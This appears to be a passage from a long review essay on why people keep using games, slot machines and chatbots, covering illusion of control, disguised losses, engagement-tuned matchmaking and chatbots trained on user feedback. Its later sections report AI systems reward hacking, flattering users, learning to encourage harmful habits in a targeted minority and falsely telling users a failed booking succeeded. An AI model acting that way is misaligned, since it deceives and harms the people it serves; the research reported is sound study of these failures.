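If need satisfaction doesn't bring people back from one day to the next, something else must. Ballou and colleagues suggest reinforcement as one possibility. People repeat what has brought them rewards before, especially when they meet the cues that came with those rewards. A player may open a game each morning because doing so has usually produced a free chest of coins, even if opening it no longer makes her feel clever. (Unpredictable rewards, as in gambling machines, come up in the next section.)

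Habit depends even less on how the last session felt. Someone who has played every evening for a year after putting the children to bed may reach for the controller as soon as the house is quiet. A bad session on Tuesday won't stop him from playing on Wednesday, because the quiet house prompts him to play. This would explain why ratings of a session predict so little. In PowerWash Simulator, the length of a player's previous session predicted the length of the next one much more reliably than need satisfaction did. That is consistent with habit, though a week off work could also produce several long sessions in a row.

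The remaining possibility is satiation, meaning that players may feel they have had enough after a satisfying session. If satisfaction draws some players back and lets others stop, the average effect could be close to zero even though satisfaction matters to both groups. The Little Alchemy players were less likely to continue after a success, which fits this idea. But the PowerWash players returned slightly sooner after satisfying sessions, when satiation should have kept them away longer.

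Self-determination theorists deny that psychological needs work like hunger, partly on the basis of research by Sheldon and Gunz. *The Effects of Need Satisfaction and Dissatisfaction on Flourishing*, a study of young Chinese gamers, reports that Sheldon and Gunz found that unmet needs made people want the missing experience, but plenty of satisfaction did not make them want it less. Ballou and colleagues object that such evidence mostly concerns what people say they want, and that satiation might still affect what they do.

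The play logs don't directly support any of these explanations. All of them are compatible with a weak link between need satisfaction and play, but so is the fact that people have other things to do. A nurse starting a double shift won't play tonight, even if she enjoyed playing last night. Telling the explanations apart would require an experiment, such as moving the free coins to a different time of day and recording whether players changed when they played.

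### Where the needs could still matter

The logs rule out a large effect from one session to the next among keen adult players. They are much weaker evidence about differences between games, because PowerWash Simulator players were all playing the same game and the first study's participants were mostly playing games they already liked enough to own. A game that made people feel helpless would have lost most of its players before any researcher could survey them. Need satisfaction might therefore determine which games survive and which ones a person takes up, even if it doesn't determine whether she plays on a particular day. Such an effect would matter a good deal to a company choosing between two designs.

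Slower effects are also possible. Someone may need twenty good sessions before she expects the next to be good, or a month of bad ones before she gives up. The 30-day study compared people's averages over the whole month and found no sign that those with more satisfying games played on more days, but the interval (−0.29 to 0.37) was too wide to rule out a link. Some play was also missing from the logs, including anything on a PlayStation, and missing play tends to make real links look weaker.

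Ballou and colleagues' sample of 555 probably included few people whose play is out of control. Luján-Barrera and colleagues put gaming disorder at about 3% of gamers worldwide, which would be about 17 people in the sample, and even a strong pattern among them could vanish in the average. The sample had nobody under 18, whereas three of the surveys above were of adolescents. Ballou and colleagues also measured whether people played, not whether they wanted to stop and couldn't. Their results therefore weaken the idea that unmet needs drive ordinary play, but they leave open the need density hypothesis as an account of disorder. The evidence for that account comes mainly from surveys in which frustration matters and the interaction is small or absent.

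The most likely reading is that people can like a product for one reason and keep using it for another. The man building his running club's website may like his coding agent because it makes him feel capable. He may still be typing at two in the morning because each request brings a quick reply and he has fallen into a rhythm. If so, an agent that did the same work just as fast but did less to make him feel capable might keep him up just as late. Ballou and colleagues similarly suggest that, for parents and clinicians, adding friction and removing cues may work better than making play more fulfilling.

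If users said in a survey that they feel masterful, and usage logs showed that they stay too long, that would not establish that the feeling keeps them there. Researchers could get stronger evidence from an experiment that weakens the feeling of mastery in one version of a product, leaves the rewards and speed unchanged, and measures whether people stop sooner.

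## How can a machine make people feel skilled or in control when they are not?

Slot machines are useful for studying false feelings of mastery because a random number generator determines each result and nothing a player does can improve the odds. Researchers can also change the sounds, pictures or buttons while keeping the payouts the same, to see how each feature affects players.

### The illusion of control

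The psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, each a card showing a football player. She let 27 workers choose their card and handed cards to the other 26. Shortly before the draw, she asked what they would accept to sell the ticket back. Those who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though all the tickets had the same chance of winning.

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, took this as a sign that the choosers felt more likely to win. She defined the illusion of control as an expectation of success higher than the real odds justify. She argued that games of chance produce it when they share features with games of skill, such as choice, competition or familiarity. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer’s Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe another of her lottery studies. Some buyers learned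 their three numbers over several days, and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% refused, compared with 32% of the others.

But a high asking price doesn't prove that someone expects to win. A worker may like the player on the card, or dread seeing the ticket win after selling it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to get what they want. In one, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. Participants bet 21 cents on average whether they chose their number or got a random one. None of the first nine experiments found an effect of choice.

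When the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes, some people who chose their own box rated it the most likely to win, but they had thought so before they chose it. For example, a few people may believe that the middle box is lucky. They will take it if they can choose, but will usually get a different one if a computer assigns the boxes. As a group, people who choose will then look more confident than people who are assigned a box, even though choosing changed nobody's mind.

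In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. About 22% gave the boxes unequal odds, whether they had chosen a box or been given one. Such beliefs were more common among people with more gambling problems and among those who believed in things like fate and horoscopes. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried four times to reproduce Langer's effect of choice and failed each time.

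So choice by itself probably does little to make people overrate their chances. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people give up money to keep a choice, because they can value choosing without believing it helps them win. Clark and Wohl still think choice can amplify a belief that a game involves more than chance. A lottery player who picks her children's birthdays already thinks those numbers are special, and choosing them lets her act on that belief.

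### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine that pays for three cherries. In a game of skill, near misses are informative. A basketball player whose shots have started hitting the rim is probably improving and has good reason to continue. But a gambler who gets two cherries learns nothing about the next spin.

*Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with a simple slot machine that had two reels of six pictures. On some trials the participant picked a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer did. The right reel then spun, and the participant won 50p if it stopped on the same picture, which happened on one trial in six. The matching picture stopped one place away from the winning line on two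 trials in six, and further away on the other three.

Forty volunteers rated their reactions as they played. They found near misses more unpleasant than other losses, yet they were keener to continue after a near miss if they had picked the picture themselves, and only then. Clark and colleagues suggest that gamblers take a near miss as evidence that they are getting better at the game, which is easier to believe when they made the pick. The volunteers also rated their chances of winning higher when they picked, which seems to contradict Klusowski and colleagues, unless people picked pictures they already considered lucky.

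Another 15 volunteers played in a brain scanner. Near misses increased activity in the ventral striatum and the insula, two regions that also responded to wins. The increase occurred no matter who had picked the picture, so activity in those regions can't explain why it mattered who picked.

The effect on motivation has held up. Palmer et al. (2023) tested near misses on an online slot machine in a series of preregistered experiments, each with about 150 to 170 people. After a near miss, players had a stronger desire to continue, started the next spin sooner and bet more on it than after other losses. But players found near misses more pleasant than other losses, the opposite of the 2009 result. A repeat of the experiment confirmed this, so the effect doesn't require frustration.

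There is less evidence that near misses make people play for longer. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the experiments and found inconsistent results. In one of the most cited, by Kassinove and Schare, the machine eventually stopped producing wins and near misses, and the researchers counted how many more times people played. Those who had seen near misses on 30% of spins played about 10 more times, compared with 6 or 7 for those who had seen them on 15% or 45%. The numbers varied so much within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference.

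Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own version with students, who paid 5 cents a play for a one-in-five chance of 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Some students got near misses in place of wins, and others got losses that looked less like a win. Among the 178 who were still playing, the two groups did not differ reliably in how long they continued. Stange and Dixon (2020) found a similar result with scratch cards, where near misses increased people's urge to gamble without affecting how many cards they bought, according to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

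### Losses disguised as wins

On a traditional slot machine, the player bets on one line of symbols and either wins or gets nothing. Many newer machines accept bets on 20 or more lines at once. Suppose a player bets one cent on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 15 cents. The machine plays music while the display counts up to 15, as it would for a win, even though she has lost 5 cents. After 100 such spins, she would have lost $5 and heard music every time.

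No real machine does this on every spin. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) based a simulator on a commercial machine's programming documents and had regular gamblers play two versions for 250 spins each. Both versions cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money bet.

| 250 spins at 20 cents | 20 lines | 1 line |
|---|---|---|
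| Losses paying nothing | 168 | 237 |
| Losses disguised as wins | 49 | 0 |
| Real wins | 33 | 13 |
| Average real win | $1.23 | $3.55 |
| Total lost out of $50 | about $3.80 | about $3.80 |

A slot machine player who bets on 20 lines hears 82 celebrations, 49 of them for spins that lost money. A player who bets on one line hears 13, all for real wins, and ends up with the same amount of money. Of the 136 gamblers in the analysis, 103 preferred the 20-line game. Losses disguised as wins may not be the only reason, because the 20-line game also had more real wins, though they were smaller.

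People's bodies respond to disguised losses much as they do to wins. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues had students who were new to slot machines play a real one, betting $3.75 across 15 lines on each spin. They measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal that rises with sweating, in 40 of the students. Wins and disguised losses produced similar responses, both larger than the response to ordinary losses. Heart rate did differ, though, slowing most after real wins. The paper also quotes a game designer, Nathan Leland, who told the anthropologist Natasha Schüll that "Positive reinforcement hides loss".

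Arousal doesn't show what someone believes, so researchers in other experiments asked players to estimate their wins. In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2013), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each block contained 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. The gamblers were then asked how many times they had won more than they bet, and they guessed 33 for the silent block and 36 for the block with sound.

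*"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (Myles, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment in which 940 people watched a short video of slot machine play with two real wins. People whose video also contained three disguised losses counted 3.02 wins on average, while those whose video had none counted 2.14. Experienced gamblers made the mistake too. The difference amounts to counting about one disguised loss in three as a win, which raised the average count by about 40%.

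A negative sound can have the opposite effect. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020), playing one after disguised losses made players' pauses before the next spin more like their pauses after ordinary losses.

### Unpredictable rewards

If a machine paid out on every fifth play, a player would soon learn which plays would lose, and if the fifth play didn't pay, she would know that something had changed. Gambling machines work more like a random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. If that chance is one in five, the probability of losing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After ten losses, a player therefore can't tell whether she is unlucky or the machine has stopped paying, and the next play might still win.

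Pisklak and colleagues also trained pigeons to peck for a one-in-five chance of food, then stopped the food. Over the next five sessions, the birds pecked about 570 to 780 more times on average, depending on the experiment and on what they saw when they lost. The study had no comparison group with predictable food, so we can't tell how much of this persistence came from unpredictability. Pigeons presumably don't judge their own skill, so rewards can keep an animal responding without making it feel skilled. The same could be true of people who keep using a product.

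Unpredictable rewards can also create a false feeling of skill, because some people get lucky early. With a one-in-five chance of winning, about a quarter of players will win at least twice in their first five plays. Langer and Roth asked people to guess the results of 30 coin tosses. People whose correct guesses came mostly at the start rated their guessing ability higher than those whose correct guesses came mostly at the end. Later researchers have reproduced this result, so the evidence that early success causes an illusion of control is stronger than the evidence that choice does. Lucky beginners also have the most reason to keep playing, so many of a game's regulars may overestimate how much they know.

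Experienced gamblers find explanations for random results too. Clark and Wohl describe research by Gaboury and Ladouceur, who asked gamblers to say their thoughts aloud while playing a real slot machine and, in a second experiment, roulette. Most of what the gamblers said about the game was wrong. Gamblers can find a reason to bet after a losing run, because a win seems due, or after a win, because their luck seems to have changed.

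Video games also use random rewards. A loot box is a virtual container that holds a random prize, such as a weapon or an outfit for a character, and players often open it with a key they buy. *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions in the Relationship Between Motivations, Problem Gaming* (Gibson, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that players' arousal and their urge to open more boxes vary with how rare the prize is.

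### Controls that do nothing

A placebo control is a button or setting that makes people feel more in control without affecting the result. One example is the "stopper" button on some slot machines, which halts the spinning reels. A player who presses it and wins may feel that her timing was good. But the machine settles the result when the reels start to spin, and the button only affects how soon she sees it.

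The choice of how many lines to play is more deceptive because it does affect the game. Playing more lines brings more frequent small wins, as the table shows, but does not change the percentage of stakes that the machine pays back. A player can spend an evening adjusting the lines and see the pattern of wins change each time, without affecting how much of each dollar she can expect to keep.

Placebo controls also exist outside gambling. In a 2018 study of social media feeds, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Placebo settings suit feeds well because users rarely know what a feed would have shown them otherwise. When the feed surprised participants, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings worked at random.

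A false belief in control can do people good. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing. Unlike a gambler deciding whether to stake more money, the patients had no decision to make that depended on whether their control was real.

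### Dark flow

Some slot machine players become so absorbed that they lose track of time and of everything around them. Dixon and colleagues call this state dark flow. It has the deep concentration of flow and the smooth movement from one action to the next, but it lacks the two main conditions for flow. Players' skill can't match the challenge because the game requires no skill, and disguised losses prevent them from seeing clearly how they are doing.

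The researchers measure dark flow by asking players to rate five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", from "not at all" to "extremely". None of the statements is about skill or feedback, so a chess player in ordinary flow could give the same answers as a gambler. The researchers can call the absorption they measure dark only because of what they know about the game.

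In the 2017 study, Dixon and colleagues recruited the gamblers in the lobby of an Ontario casino and deliberately included many with gambling problems. Scores for problem gambling correlated 0.57 with dark flow in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. The correlation was strong even in the one-line game, so people can evidently reach this state without disguised losses. Problem gambling had almost no correlation with how much people enjoyed either game.

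Dark flow in the 20-line game also correlated 0.51 with symptoms of depression. Dixon and colleagues think some depressed people gamble because absorption stops them brooding. Some problem gamblers had told them that playing slots was the only time they weren't thinking about the sadness in their lives. Players with more dark flow were more likely to expect gambling to improve their mood. But these are correlations from a single session, and gambling losses can also make people depressed. If the explanation is right, a product could keep such people using it by giving them relief, even if it never made them feel skilled.

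### Comparing an AI product with a slot machine

The computer scientist Rachel Thomas compares AI coding tools with slot machines in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). The comparison could also apply to other AI products, but only those with three testable features: results that vary unpredictably, feedback that overstates success, and options that barely change the outcome.

Researchers could measure unpredictability by sending a product the same request many times and comparing the results. They should also ask experienced users to predict which requests will succeed. If those users predict well, the product is difficult to use but practice will help, as it does with a violin but not with a slot machine.

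A product overstates success when it reports more successes than it delivers. The 20-line game produced 82 celebrations for 33 real wins, about five for every two. An AI agent would match that ratio if it reported 50 finished tasks and only 20 passed an independent check. Praise is also feedback, so an AI companion that called every poem wonderful would overstate success even if it never misreported a fact.

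When an AI tool gives a poor answer, users often reword the request and credit the new wording if the next answer is better. But the tool might also have given a better answer if they had sent the original request again. To test this, researchers could send the reworded request half the time and the original the other half. If both did equally well, rewording would be a placebo control like the stopper button on a slot machine, at least for that kind of request. If the reworded requests did better, the user would have a real skill.

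Even a product that met all three conditions would differ from a slot machine, because an AI tool often produces something worth having. A slot machine that pays back 92.4% takes about 1.5 cents from each 20-cent spin on average, and nothing the player does will change that, so a gambler who keeps playing after two losses can expect to lose more money. If a request to an AI tool takes a minute, works one time in three and saves an hour when it does, it is sensible to try again after two failures.

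The average can still hide a lot of waste. The man with the running club got a calendar and a sign-up form from his coding agent, and both may be worth far more than the evening he spent on them. But if nobody in the club wanted reminders, the hours he spent on those after midnight gained him nothing.

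## How are games and chatbots tuned to keep people using them?

Slot machine designers decide which losing spins to present as wins. Games and chatbots can acquire features with a similar effect unintentionally, through engagement optimisation. This means adjusting a product, by experiment or machine learning, to increase measures such as time spent, return visits or spending.

### The tuning loop

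The company chooses a measure, such as the share of players who come back the next day. It then runs an A/B test, in which a random half of its players get a changed version and the other half keep the old one. If the changed version does better, everyone gets it, and the company tests the next change against it.

Suppose 40% of a puzzle game's 200,000 players return the next day. A designer who hates to see people stuck suggests that the game quietly deal an easier board after three failures. The company tests this on half the players, and 41% of them return, compared with 40% of the rest. With 100,000 people in each group, that gap is far too large to be luck, so the company keeps the change. Small gains also compound, so twenty changes that each raised the return rate by 1% of its current value would take it from 40% to nearly 49%.

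A player who fails a level three times and then clears it will naturally think she has improved. The designer might also test a version that tells players when a board is easier. If only 40.3% of players return to that version, the company will keep the one that doesn't tell them. It will then have selected the version in which players overrate themselves, even though nobody at the company wanted that or measured whether it happened.

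The same loop also selects changes that have nothing to do with mastery, such as faster loading or a free coin every morning. In the play logs described earlier, how competent people felt in a game hardly predicted whether they played again the next day, so many of the changes that pass these tests probably don't work by making people feel competent. The loop keeps a false feeling of competence only if it raises the measure or accompanies another change that does.

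### Adjusting the difficulty

The game publisher Electronic Arts has used a system with real players that adjusts a game's difficulty to keep them playing. Its researchers described it in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017). Designers had long made games easier when a player seemed frustrated, but they had no target for how much easier to make them. The researchers chose playing time as the target and drew a player's progress through the levels as a graph. From each point she may clear the level, fail and try again, or quit, and the difficulty changes the odds of each. The system picks the difficulties that should keep her playing longest. A level that is too hard may make her quit, while a run of very easy ones will bring her to the end of the game sooner.

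Electronic Arts put the system into several games, and engagement rose by up to 9%, with no real effect on revenue. The typical gain was presumably smaller. The two preregistered experiments described earlier found that matching difficulty to skill had no effect on engagement or behaviour. These results can all be right, because the Electronic Arts system is designed to increase playing time directly and will set a difficulty that poorly matches a player's skill if that keeps her playing longer.

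The company also holds a patent on difficulty adjustment, issued in May 2019. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* describes it as covering a way to change a level by choosing its seed, the number from which a game generates its supposedly random contents. Two people on level 12 could then face different odds while believing they were playing the same level. A player who didn't know this couldn't tell whether she had cleared the level through skill or because she got an easy seed. But a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from using an idea, so we can't tell from it which games, if any, choose seeds this way.

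### Choosing opponents

In a game between two people, the difficulty depends mostly on the opponent. Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair match. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible leave. Several of them worked at Electronic Arts, and they used data from one of its popular games. They first looked at how the rate of players leaving, or churn, varied with a player's last three results.

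| Last three results (latest last) | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Players who had just ended a losing run with a win were about half as likely to leave as those who had lost three times, and less likely than those who had won three times. The losses may not be what made players leave, since tiredness makes people both play badly and stop playing.

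The system then looks for the set of pairs with the lowest total churn risk:

$$\min_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \left(c_{ij} + c_{ji}\right)$$

*M* is a way of pairing up everyone who is waiting, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the probability that player *i* leaves after a match against player *j*. To estimate *c*ᵢⱼ, the system predicts the result from the two players' skill ratings. It then uses each player's recent history to predict how likely that player is to leave after a win, a loss or a draw.

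This can favour unfair matches. In an invented example, four people are waiting to play a game that has no draws. Two are strong players who have each lost their last three matches, and two are weak players who have each just won.

| Risk of leaving | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each strong player | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Each weak player | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If the two strong players meet, the winner's churn risk is 0.02 and the loser's is 0.10. If the two weak players meet, the winner's is 0.03 and the loser's is 0.05, so the even matches have a summed churn risk of 0.20. If each strong player instead meets a weak one and is certain to win, the strong players add 0.02 each and the weak players 0.05 each. That total is only 0.14, so the system chooses the lopsided matches.

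Each weak player's risk of leaving has risen from an average of 0.04 to 0.05, but the total still falls because each strong player's risk has dropped from 0.06 to 0.02. The strong players will probably think they have recovered their form, and the weak ones may think they have lost theirs, although nobody's skill has changed. The system lowers the total by giving wins to the people whom another loss would drive away. This wouldn't work if everyone responded to wins and losses in the same way, because every match has one winner and one loser, so every set of pairs would have the same total.

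Chen and colleagues show that if a player's risk of quitting depends only on their latest result, fair matches keep the most players when the risk after a draw is lower than the average of the risks after a win and after a loss. When the risk after a draw is higher than that average, fair matches keep the fewest.

They tested their system only in simulation. They built its models of skill and churn from 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people, then simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for pools of 100 to 500 players. They counted players as churned if they didn't play again within eight hours, and about half churned after each match. In pools of 200 or more, the system kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than skill matching did. In pools of 100 it kept 1.2% fewer, which lowers the average gain across all pools to about 0.3%.

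Chen and colleagues calculate that a gain of 0.7% would grow to 15% over 20 matches, assuming it never shrinks. Their simulation used the same churn model to choose opponents and to decide who left, so it couldn't have revealed whether the model was wrong about real players. They reported no live test and gave no evidence that Electronic Arts ever matched players this way. They pointed out that a company could replace churn with another target, such as play time or spending.

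### Activision's tests on live players

Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, matches players mainly by connection quality and waiting time, and gives less weight to skill, according to its *Matchmaking Series* (2024). In early 2024, in what PC Gamer described as a secret experiment, it tested looser skill rules on half of the North American players of one Call of Duty game.

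After a month, Activision divided the players into ten groups by skill. In nine of the groups, players were less likely to return to the game within 14 days than players under the usual rules. Only the most skilled tenth were more likely to return. Players in eight of the groups were more likely to quit mid-match, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone. The company admits that the fall in returns may look small, but it expects the effect to compound. When the weakest players leave, the next weakest start losing more often and have more reason to leave too.

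Activision also tried matching players more closely by skill than usual. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse time, and the company didn't adopt the change. It says only that it wants a balance, but it may have had commercial reasons to protect its best players.

These results differ from the example with four players, in which lopsided matches kept more people playing. The system that Chen and colleagues proposed would give lopsided matches to players who could tolerate a loss, whereas Activision relaxed the rules for everyone in its test, so those matches fell on players more or less at random. Activision's test shows that tuning a game for retention can make it fairer. Its players apparently disliked losing badly more than they enjoyed winning easily, except for the tenth who were likely to be the easy winners.

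A losing streak is poor evidence that a game is managing a player's results, though players who suspect this often point to one. Activision notes that about 3% of players would lose five matches in a row even if every match were perfectly balanced. A player would need the company's records to know whether it had chosen her opponents to keep her playing.

### Training chatbots on what users do

A company can test two versions of a game level against each other, but a chatbot can give too many different replies to test each one. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a user will react to a reply. They use its scores to choose among possible replies or to train the chatbot.

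The reward model learns from what users do at the time. A woman who shows a chatbot her business plan can tell at once whether she likes the answer, but she may need a year to find out whether it was right. If she rates it immediately, praise for a bad plan can earn the same thumbs-up as good advice. Training on many such ratings makes pleasing answers more common, whether or not they are correct. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. (What flattery does to users is the next section's subject.)

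Researchers at Chai, whose app lets people chat with AI friends and fictional characters, tested this kind of tuning early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on conversations from the app. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another whether she would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and a third whether she would do both. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. New users got one of these systems or an ordinary chatbot for 30 days.

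| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the ordinary chatbot. The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 points, so the second and third systems may have been equally good at bringing people back. The first system produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a company that measured only conversation length would have kept the one that did least to bring people back. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and return more because they enjoy the conversation, but didn't ask users how they felt about the time they had spent.

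Meta has since run the loop on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected conversations, paid people to pick the more engaging of two replies, and trained reward models on their choices. It used the reward models to train a new chatbot, tested it on a random group of users for a week, and then repeated the process. Meta also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

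Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them when they did). Some of the gains came from new features. In one version, the chatbot began sending pictures that nobody had asked for.

The share of replies with a positive tone also rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, while preachy replies became less common. A positive tone isn't necessarily false, and Nie and colleagues didn't measure whether the characters' praise was deserved. But if people stay longer with cheerful characters, a loop like this will make the characters more cheerful regardless of the user's situation.

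The fifth version that Meta released after the launch did worse. One reward model rated its replies above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, yet users engaged with it 2.9% less deeply. Its replies had also filled up with emojis. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but didn't appeal to people. Meta now treats it as a warning sign if a reward model favors a new version more than 65% of the time.

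A model is reward hacking when it scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example from Meta's general-purpose chatbot, which they trained partly to get heart emojis from users on its replies. When they gave hearts the greatest weight, users left 28% more of them, although the rate rose only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

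Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so this chatbot started saying goodbye too early. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing nonsense. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding the chatbot for pleasing people had made it worse at prolonging conversations, so a company that wants both has to choose how much weight to give each.

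### Learning whom to flatter

Ratings from a small minority can also change how a model treats that minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on the reactions of simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

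This is hard to detect from averages. The model trained with the 2% scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data improved scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave the chatbot poor ratings when it admitted the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, and they believed it. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove the bad conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking.

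All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided what would please each one, so the results don't measure how many real people reward a chatbot for misleading them. They do show that a model can learn to treat such people differently, even if they are rare, when its training rewards it for doing so. The models were small by today's standards, and a more capable one should be better at working out whom it is talking to.

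### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, OpenAI had also seen the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse.

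OpenAI's checks before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

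OpenAI now says the release was "the wrong call" and that it will let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given after a single reply doesn't measure how someone feels after a month of being agreed with.

The thumbs-up reward was new, but OpenAI had apparently been training on users' preferences for longer. According to the press report *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. GPT-4o's success with users came largely from training on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did little better on the company's own tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned against relying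 too much on these signals, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

Competition makes it harder to give up such signals. Gizmodo, citing a New York Times report, wrote that OpenAI's executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025, six months after the withdrawal. They thought a safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and they set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. A more useful chatbot can also attract more daily users, so the goal doesn't show that OpenAI returned to flattery.

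### The makers' case

Companies can reply that people generally return to things worth returning to, so a drop in returning customers is a good reason to worry about a product's quality. Some evidence supports this view. Activision has found that players report less fun when more of them quit matches, so a change that reduces quitting probably makes the game more enjoyable. Chai's users came back more when the chatbot gave replies they didn't want to replace.

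The evidence that hearts measure satisfaction is weaker. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, with 8% higher odds for an extra ten percentage points. But only one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so ten points is a very large difference. And enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more, whatever the chatbot does.

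Companies don't always profit from longer use. If a customer pays a fixed monthly fee for a coding agent, every extra hour she spends with it uses the maker's computing power and brings in no extra revenue. The maker does best if she finishes quickly, is pleased with the result and renews her subscription. A company that sells advertisements or charges for each request gains more from keeping her there. Even with a fixed fee, though, the maker gains if she feels more productive than she is, because she will renew for that reason too.

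Retention figures also count a contented regular and someone who keeps trying to stop the same way. Both come back on day 30, so a change that brings back more of either will pass the test. Asking users whether they are having fun wouldn't reliably separate the two groups, because some people in Bennett and Mekler's study enjoyed a technology they also felt compelled to use. A company could instead ask a random sample of users, a week later, whether they were glad to have spent the time, and reject any change that raised retention but lowered the share who said yes.

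## Do chatbots make people feel more capable than they are?

A chatbot can improve someone's work without misleading her about how much of it she could have done herself. To tell whether it has misled her, we need to measure how well she does with the AI, how well she does without it, and how well she believes she does.

Suppose a student gets 16 of 20 physics problems right with a chatbot and would get 9 right alone. The chatbot really did raise her score by seven, but she can still have a false feeling of competence in two ways. She may overrate the work, believing that 19 of her answers are right, which will hurt her when someone marks it. She may also overrate her own ability, believing she could get 14 right alone, which will hurt her in an exam where she can't use the chatbot.

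People also overrate their abilities without AI. To blame a chatbot for a user's overconfidence, researchers have to show that the user would have judged their own ability more accurately without it.

### Guessing one's own score

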